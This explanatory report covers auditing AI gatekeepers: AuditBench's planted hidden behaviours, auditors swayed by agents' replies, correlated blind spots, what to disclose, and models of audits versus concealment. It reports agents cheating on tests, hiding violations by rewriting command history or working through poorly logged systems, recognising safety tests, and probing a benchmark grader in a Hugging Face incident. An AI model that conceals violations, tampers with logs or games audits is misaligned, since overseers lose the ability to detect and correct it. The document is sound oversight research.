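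Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that an outside firm using the audited agent's model family would find and report only 8.9 percent of the faults it was worst at catching. An internal team with different technology and better-protected records would report 51.6 percent. They chose the inputs rather than measuring them, so the figures don't predict how real audits would perform. The figures illustrate how hiring an outside auditor could achieve less than changing the auditor's model.

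Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person to issue the final opinion and have the authority to withhold it, whatever tools the auditor uses. This establishes who is accountable, but it does not prove that the person checked anything before signing.

### How automated auditing agents work

Anthropic introduced three auditing agents in 2025 and used them in its work on the Claude 4 models. The *investigator* holds conversations with a model, searches its training data and examines its internal activity with interpretability tools. It forms a hypothesis, for example that the model recommends bottled water too often, and designs a test for it. Anthropic tested the investigator on the model with a hidden aim that three of four human teams had uncovered. A single investigator succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. The rate rose to 42 percent when many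 investigators worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings. Anthropic had also used this model while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate how well the agent would do on other models.

The *evaluation agent* writes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88 percent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The *red-teaming agent* searches more broadly by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

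#### AuditBench

A few test models cannot show which auditing tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. The team trained each behaviour into some models with conversations that demonstrated it and into others with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

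The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. Sheshadri and colleagues had it keep a log of its observations and a list of possible behaviours, then submit up to ten guesses at the end. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set-up.

| What the agent could use | Audits with a correct guess |
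|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a method of steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and the results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper that writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a helper model to produce many varied prompts and return the results together. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

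A good tool helped the agent audit the model that praised Anthropic researchers. In ordinary conversation the model behaved normally, and the agent rarely found anything. When the tool had the model write users' messages, some of the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

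Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent concludes from it. Petri, for example, had run with its standard scenarios, which mostly concern sabotage and did not match the planted behaviours well. Its summaries led the agent to pursue ideas such as self-preservation and miss behaviours it would otherwise have found. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on models trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confession. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and with the stronger method, success averaged 22 percent across all set-ups, and no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

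#### How realistic are planted behaviours?

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an auditor should find. They lack this knowledge for real models, but the planted test is less realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training may leave recognisable traces inside a model, whereas a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find. Their results support this concern, because the same behaviours were much easier to find in some models than in others, and only the training differed. Nobody knows which training method, if any, resembles the way a frontier model would acquire a hidden aim.

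The scoring is also generous. An audit with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, but a company would have to investigate all ten. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger auditor might do better.

Automated auditors have also found real behaviours outside artificial tests. For example, Anthropic's red-teaming agent found some of the behaviours that the company reported for Claude 4. These discoveries do not show what share of a model's problems the method finds.

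None of AuditBench's models oversees other AI systems. To test an auditor of gatekeepers in the same way, researchers would need a set of gatekeepers with planted faults, such as one that approves any deletion requested in French.

### Does the audited system's account sway the auditor?

The system under test can mislead its auditor. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that AI overseers approved flawed requests about 19 percentage points more often when the requesting agent tried to persuade them, partly because the overseers then had more chances to approve. Even when the audited party makes no attempt to persuade, an auditor normally lets it respond, because the response may contain evidence the auditor lacked.

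In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rohit Krishnan tested how an AI agent's reply to an audit affects the auditor's verdict. He used 150 invented cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI agent made a decision that its evidence did not quite support. An AI auditor gave a private verdict, the agent usually replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

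In 12 percent of cases, the auditor objected at first but then called the decision compliant, sometimes with caveats, despite receiving no new evidence. In one case, the agent conceded that a model had performed poorly for some small-business customers but suggested that disclosure and later testing would address the problem. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the rate to 4 percent. When the agent could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases.

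Twenty-five cases is a small sample. If the true error rate without a reply were also 12 percent, 25 cases in a row without a mistake would still occur about 4 percent of the time. Krishnan also deliberately made every case borderline, so 12 percent is not an estimate for ordinary audits.

Two larger studies of related questions disagree. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 AI judges an image, a question and an answer, with or without an explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42 percent of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 30 percent when they saw a plain one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw an explanation, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points and barely reflected the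 change. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

Li found no such effect for code. In a randomised test, three judges assessed about 2,100 code changes, once with the agent's closing message and once without it. Including the message shifted each judge's acceptance rate for failed changes by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points. An average increase of more than about 3.5 points is unlikely for any of the judges.

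Timing may explain part of the difference between Krishnan's result and Li's. Li's judges saw the message together with the code and gave one verdict, while Krishnan's auditor objected first and then read a reply to its objection. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept a conflicting answer more often when a user presents it as a challenge than when the models see both answers side by side. Timing cannot explain the result with images, where the judges also gave a single verdict. The type of task or the choice of judges may matter more there, since the open models were swayed most.

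Using a separate model as the auditor is not enough to prevent visible reasoning from misleading the audit. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that such reasoning misled judges in much the same way whether they assessed their own answers or another model's.

Krishnan suggests that once an auditor has objected that a requirement lacks support, it should withdraw the objection only if the other side supplies evidence for that requirement or the auditor explains why the requirement does not apply. Krishnan worries that this rule is too strict, since a better argument about the same facts can be a good reason to change a verdict. For a gatekeeper's audit, the company could send such cases to a person, who could compare the recorded objection, reply and final verdict to see what changed.

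### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

If an overseer and an auditor each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1 percent. Among 1,000 harmful actions, the overseer misses 100, and the auditor misses 10 of those 100.

Now suppose the auditor shares the overseer's blind spot in half of the missed cases. It misses all 50 of those, plus 10 percent of the other 50, so 55 harmful actions, or 5.5 percent of the total, go undetected.

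| | Auditor's misses among the 900 actions the overseer caught | Auditor's misses among the 100 it let through | Auditor's total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Shared blind spot | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The auditor misses 100 of the 1,000 actions in both rows, so a test of its overall accuracy would not reveal the shared blind spot. The company has to test it on actions that the overseer is known to have missed. Even 20 such cases would usually be enough to distinguish the two situations, since the auditor would miss about 2 of them in one situation and 11 in the other.

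Ghanem and Al-Bander express the same relationship with a correlation, ρ, between the two systems' errors. If both have the miss rate m,

share that escapes both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If an overseer and an auditor each miss 10 percent of problems (m = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m) = 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. If ρ is 1, the auditor catches nothing that the overseer missed.

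#### How strongly do models' errors correlate?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlated among AI judges that chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right more than 90 percent of the time. Yet the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With that correlation, an overseer and an auditor that each missed 10 percent of harmful actions would let about 6 percent through. Gatekeepers' errors may correlate more or less strongly than those of judges comparing answers.

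Buying the auditor from another company may therefore help less than hoped. Across the six frontier judges in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as within one company's models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found a higher correlation between models from the same developer, so a different supplier is still the safer choice. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated with those of models built specifically for making decisions.

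A weaker auditor can be useful if it makes different mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, although the small models were wrong about 34 percent of the time. When the formula is adjusted for unequal miss rates, it predicts that a frontier overseer and a small auditor would both miss 4.4 percent of problems, compared with 4.8 percent for a frontier overseer and a frontier auditor whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. But the small model would raise many more false alarms, which somebody would have to review.

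Adding more auditors with the same blind spot helps very little. In the example with 1,000 harmful actions, a second such auditor would reduce the average number that escape from 55 to 50.5, and a third would reduce it to 50.05, because 50 of the actions fall in the blind spot and none of the auditors can detect them. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that real blind spots may be less absolute, in which case extra auditors would help more.

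Agreement among AI auditors is weak evidence because their judgments are not independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, ten small judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Treating every vote as independent made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28 percent of comparisons where a sounder test found no significant difference.

### What an AI auditor has to disclose

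An automated audit's result can depend on details that a reader is unlikely to guess. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents, varying the material they gave its auditor while leaving the agents unchanged. When they added records of an agent's work on a related benchmark and a summary of that benchmark, the agent's average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Across the tests, the summary alone produced most of the increase. When they gave the auditor real software to make its scenarios more lifelike, an agent's average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3.

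For an audit of a gatekeeper, the report should disclose at least five things. The examples continue the invented audit of 10,000 approvals.

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Model family and version | The auditor and the gatekeeper run on named models from different developers |
| Prompt and other material | The full instructions and the gatekeeper's written rules, but not its rationales |
| Tools | A log search and reruns of stored inputs, with a count of how often the auditor used each |
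| Tests on known cases | It caught 46 of 50 planted harmful approvals and 9 of 20 that the gatekeeper had missed in the past, and wrongly flagged 3 of 200 harmless ones |
| Checks by people | They reread all 40 reported problems and rejected 6, then read 300 of the other 9,960 approvals and found 1 harmful one |

Readers need to know the model families to judge whether a shared blind spot is likely. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap an auditor's grade for technical independence at 1 out of 3 if the auditor won't name its model, on the principle that an unknown model cannot count as independent. Readers also need the tool-use counts because AuditBench showed that an agent may have a good tool and never call it.

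The test results have to include false alarms as well as misses, and should count refusals. Slater and colleagues had to replace Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because it refused too often, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to act as the auditor in some tests of harmful requests. If a report left out these refusals, readers could assume that the auditor had examined those cases and found nothing.

In the example, the auditor caught 92 percent of the planted approvals but only 45 percent of those the gatekeeper had missed, which suggests that the two models share a blind spot. The human checks also suggest that the auditor may miss many harmful approvals. It found 34 real problems, but people found one harmful approval in a sample of 300 from the 9,960 it passed, which implies about 33 among all those it passed. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 180, so the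 company should have people read more of those approvals before it relies on the audit.

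## Choosing what to publish and what to keep confidential

An audit report that reveals one harmful approval in 300 helps customers decide whether to trust a gatekeeper, but it may also help someone who wants to get past the gatekeeper. The company has to decide who can see the report, and also who can see the gatekeeper's rules, thresholds, error rates, decision records and audit schedule.

Companies usually justify secrecy by saying that publication could expose personal data, reveal trade secrets, weaken security, or help people or agents game the overseer. Showing the material only to auditors, under a duty of confidentiality, avoids most of these harms. But the public then has to rely on the auditor's account of the material, so a company should publish whatever it safely can.

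### Item by item

The rules should usually be public. Developers need them to predict what the gatekeeper will block, and customers can find and fill gaps in them, such as servers that the default rules do not treat as sensitive. An attacker can notice the same gaps, but knowing that a rule forbids deleting shared branches does not make the deletion easier. The company's own list of sensitive servers should be confidential because it would show an attacker where to go, but auditors still need to see it to check that it is complete.

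*Thresholds* are more useful to an attacker, especially one who can also see scores. Someone who knows that the gatekeeper blocks at 0.80 can reword a command until it scores 0.79. The public has more use for the priorities behind the threshold, such as the weights Google DeepMind gave to false alarms and missed attacks. A company can publish those priorities and give the exact thresholds to auditors.

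The case for publication is strongest for error rates, because customers cannot judge an overseer without them. An overall miss rate does not reveal how to cause a miss, but a detailed breakdown might. For example, Google DeepMind's probe often missed attacks rewritten as stories, a finding that is useful to both other developers and attackers. A company can give such a result to auditors immediately and publish it after fixing the weakness or after a set period.

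*Decision records* contain too much private material to publish in full. Auditors need nearly all of it, and a person affected by a decision needs the part that concerns them. If the company claims that part is a trade secret, EU law lets an authority or court decide how much to disclose. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, recommends selective transparency, with access to the records relevant to an incident and an independent review. For everyone else, the company can publish totals, such as how many actions the gatekeeper reviewed, blocked and sent to a person.

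*Audit findings* can be public in considerable detail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists defects in Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming against its overseers. It objects, for example, that the argument assumes oversight without giving evidence for it. It also recommends a lower threshold for dangerous stealth, since an agent may act faster than people can or have more opportunities to do harm. Such criticism does not show an agent how to evade a particular monitor. Auditors should withhold only the steps for exploiting a weakness, and only until it is fixed.

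An agent that sees the *audit schedule*, the list of weeks or actions the auditor will examine, knows when to behave well. Publishing only that the auditor examines 1 percent of actions reveals much less, and customers need that figure to judge how closely the agent is checked. Even the percentage may be unsafe to publish, depending on how the governed system responds to it.

### Rost's six forms of opacity

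*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works while the governed party is passive but fails once that party adapts to being watched or runs its own oversight. The paper bases this claim on six arrangements: sentencing software in American courts, US approval of medical devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections, the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Each illustrates a different form of opacity. The table applies the six forms to AI overseers.

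| Form | What prevents oversight | Example with an overseer | Does disclosure solve it, according to Rost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps understandable information secret | A vendor refuses to reveal its gatekeeper's rules | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much material to review | A gatekeeper's decision depends on messages spread across dozens of agents' logs | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms into technical requirements with little public input | A committee decides which events a hiring overseer must log | Partly |
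| Epistemic | No available method can verify the claim | Tests reveal some attacks that a monitor misses but cannot prove that there are no others | No |
| Adversarial | The governed system detects the check and changes its behaviour | A coding agent recognises planted commands and refuses only those | No |
| Self-referential | The governed party runs its own oversight | An agent reviews its own work, using its own account as evidence | No |

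Publishing every log would do little to make a complex system easier to understand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, notes that when several agents share a task, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision.

The remedy for self-referential opacity is a check by someone outside the arrangement. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two cases. In one, an agent checks its own purchasing controls. In the other, an outside firm repeats the work using another vendor's model and a fixed program that matches orders, invoices and receipts. Only the outside firm would be certain to find a duplicate invoice with altered payment details.

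The same problem can affect a whole company. Singh (2026) reports in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. This access still depends on the company's consent. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want federal investigators who could compel AI companies to hand over documents after serious incidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), their proposal would legally protect some confidential information. Investigators could then examine a trade secret without publishing it.

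#### How well supported is the claim?

Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only six cases, and one of them, nuclear inspection, is an analogy. Rost devised the framework and was the only person to rate the cases with it.

The cases also cannot separate the effect of the AI's capability from the effect of the quality of the institution governing it. Rost rated each arrangement on six dimensions, including legitimacy and accountability. Voluntary commitments, which cover the most capable systems, were strained or failing on all six. Medical device regulation was strained on only one and the regulation of sentencing software on three, even though the devices are more sophisticated. The device regulator has legal powers and long experience, while the voluntary commitments have no outside enforcement, so weak institutions could explain the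 pattern as well as capable AI does.

In Rost's scheme, adaptation defeats disclosure, and disclosure also fails to solve epistemic opacity, even when the governed system is entirely passive.

Rost says that a highly capable system that was opaque only because its details were proprietary would count against the theory. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, which were among the most capable in existence, is close to such a case. The outside researchers in the 2026 pilot found weaknesses in the monitoring once they could read internal code and documents, so much of the obstacle had been secrecy. This shows that disclosure can still help people find faults where adaptive agents are involved. It does not refute Rost, who accepts that one arrangement can have several forms of opacity.

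### Does adaptation defeat all disclosure?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seems to support Rost. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), the published benchmark checked how agents had obtained their answers, but the version OpenAI ran did not. The agents reacted to the published rule by looking for ways to defeat the check, even though OpenAI wasn't running it. In this case, merely disclosing that a check existed made the agents' behaviour worse.

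*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* argues that OpenAI should not simply have run the check it had led the agents to expect, because a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. It recommends making agents think they are more likely to be caught. One way is to plant *honeytokens*, false pieces of data that alert defenders when an intruder uses them. The paper quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who expects agents to be more cautious when honeytokens might be present. A company can therefore announce that it uses honeytokens, as long as it does not say which data is false.

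Other information remains useful even when an agent knows about it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models agents that can hide their capabilities but cannot fake them. On that assumption, a published finding that an agent can get past a gatekeeper is trustworthy even if the agent recognised the test. A finding that it cannot is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have hidden its ability. This is a practical concern, since Rost reports that frontier models recognise safety tests with nearly 80 percent accuracy.

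A company can also publish what it will test and keep the test cases secret, much as an examination board publishes a syllabus but not the questions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of models that cheat on programming tasks, suggests checking their work with hidden tests drawn from the specification and recommends measuring the effect of this safeguard. Its results also show that cheating and concealment are separate problems. Kimi K3 and Qwen cheated about equally often, but Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 84 percent of its cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. A company that publishes a new rule should therefore measure both whether violations become rarer and whether agents become less open about them.

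Publishing test details, such as planted commands and the names of honeytokens, most clearly undermines the tests, because agents can adapt to them. Publishing general rules or past error rates does much less damage. Announcing a check may lead an agent either to follow the rules or to hide its violations better.

### Gans and Holden's model of audits and concealment

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse when an agent will choose one response over the other. In their model, a provider commits to a random method of auditing and sets the agent's training objective, including the size of the penalties. The agent then chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised action, it also chooses how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history or working through a part of the system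 with weaker logging.

Baum's condition for when training favours a violation, g > pL, leaves out concealment. A simple way to add it is

g > k + pdL

Here g is the agent's gain from the violation compared with following the rules, k is the agent's loss from concealing it, p is the probability of an audit, d is the probability that an audit finds the evidence, and L is the penalty. The agent benefits from violating the rules if the gain exceeds the loss from concealment plus the expected penalty.

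In an invented example, the penalty is 10. An audit finds an open violation 90 percent of the time and a hidden one 30 percent of the time, and hiding a violation lowers the agent's payoff by 2. One agent would gain 3 from a violation and another would gain 6.

| | 20% of actions audited | 50% of actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2.6 | 3.5 |
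| Agent that would gain 3 | Violates openly | Follows the rules |
| Agent that would gain 6 | Violates openly | Violates and hides it |
| Chance of catching each violation | 18% | 15% |

More auditing deters the first agent but leads the second to hide its violation. The company now catches a smaller share of the violations that remain, even though it audits more than twice as often. If it saw only that it was catching fewer violations, it could not tell how much of the decline came from better behaviour rather than better concealment. Gans and Holden also find that more auditing can increase the harm a persistent violator does to third parties.

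*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about regulators and firms. Below a certain level, extra monitoring creates more enforcement work without reducing harm, because the firm keeps redesigning its violation. If people have to review what the monitor flags, a high false-positive rate adds even more work.

#### When rare audits are enough

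In Gans and Holden's model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn before it acts what will be audited, and the provider can make the penalty large enough.

With a penalty of 10, auditing every action would not deter the agent that would gain 6 from a violation, because a hidden violation would cost it only 2 + 3 = 5. With a penalty of 2,000, auditing 1 percent of actions would be enough, because an open violation would cost it 18 on average and a hidden one 8.

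That result depends on the evidence surviving. If the agent could erase all trace of a violation, and doing so reduced its payoff by 4, it would still gain 2, whatever the penalty or audit rate. The provider would have to make erasure harder, for instance with a log outside the agent's control, or reduce the gain from the violation. It could do the latter by giving the agent credit for stopping when it cannot complete a task legitimately. Credit worth 3 would reduce the advantage of the violation from 6 to 3, which is less than the 4 the agent would lose by erasing the evidence.

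Suppose the evidence survives, but the agent can pay 1 to learn whether an action will be audited. It can then break the rules only when no audit is coming, so the size of the penalty no longer matters. The information is worth buying as long as 6(1 − p) is greater than 1, so the company would have to audit at least 83 percent of actions to remove the incentive. Large penalties let the company audit rarely, but a leak therefore undermines rare audits the most.

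Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could only lose them the credit for the task. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than giving up, and agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. OpenAI had also chosen the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. The evidence of the main violation survived the observed attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden attribute the failure to the penalty and the timing of the grader's selection.

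The model is theoretical, with no experiment showing that deployed agents respond to penalties this way. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealment if it uses the provider's resources. A company that rents its coding agent also does not control the training objective, so it cannot impose a penalty of 2,000. Protecting the evidence is more realistic for that company.

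### Public audits, secret selection

An audit can deter an agent only if the agent expects it. A company therefore has good reason to announce that audits happen, how often, and what follows a violation. In Gans and Holden's model, the agent knows the odds of being audited, and rare audits still work if the three conditions hold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, also has the auditor commit to a policy, even though it assumes the agents will settle on the response that is worst for the auditor.

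The selection of actions to audit has to stay secret until the agent has acted. Drawing the sample afterwards is safest, because there is then no list for the agent to find. The auditor can store the random numbers behind each draw so that others can later check that nobody steered the sample away from awkward cases. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) supports similar secrecy for tests, finding that hiding which tasks are tests can both expose a misaligned agent and discipline it.

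*Audit Evasion*, which models organisations that may hide a harmful problem instead of fixing it, finds that in some circumstances the auditor should follow a predetermined schedule rather than make surprise audits. For example, a company could announce the dates of its governance reviews and still choose at random which individual agent actions to check.

The company should move its logs out of the agent's reach before it announces the audits, since the announcement may prompt an agent to tamper with the logs. The announcement also has to be accurate. OpenAI's agents were preparing for a check that did not exist, so the published rule encouraged concealment without giving the company any better evidence.

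### A disclosure sheet for a gatekeeper

A disclosure sheet records these choices in one place. The example below is for a fictional company whose gatekeeper reviews a coding agent's commands. Each entry in the last column states the harm that disclosure would cause, so an auditor can challenge it. "Auditors only" means auditors can see the material in full but cannot publish it.

| Item | Public | Auditors only | Withheld, with the reason |
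|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The default rules, the date of each change and the manager responsible | The company's exceptions and its list of sensitive servers | Nothing |
| Thresholds | How the company weighs false alarms against misses | The exact thresholds, 0.50 and 0.80, and the data behind them | Nothing |
| Error rates | False-positive and miss rates for each kind of action, with the uncertainty, number of cases, version and date | Past test cases and their labels, and results that reveal an unfixed weakness | Planted commands for the next internal test, until the test is over, because a leak would invalidate it |
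| Decision records | Monthly totals of reviews, blocks and human approvals, and how affected people can request their own records | Inputs, verdicts, rationales and approvals | Passwords and access keys, because a leak would let someone into the company's systems |
| Audit schedule | The auditor's name, the weekly audit of 1 percent of actions and the consequences of a violation | The sampling method, and the random numbers after each draw | The selection, until the week is over, because an agent that knew it could misbehave elsewhere |
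| Audit findings | Every finding, the assurance level, the company's response and any access it refused | The supporting evidence, and the steps for exploiting a weakness until the company fixes it or 90 days pass | Legal advice about the findings, because disclosure could waive its legal protection |
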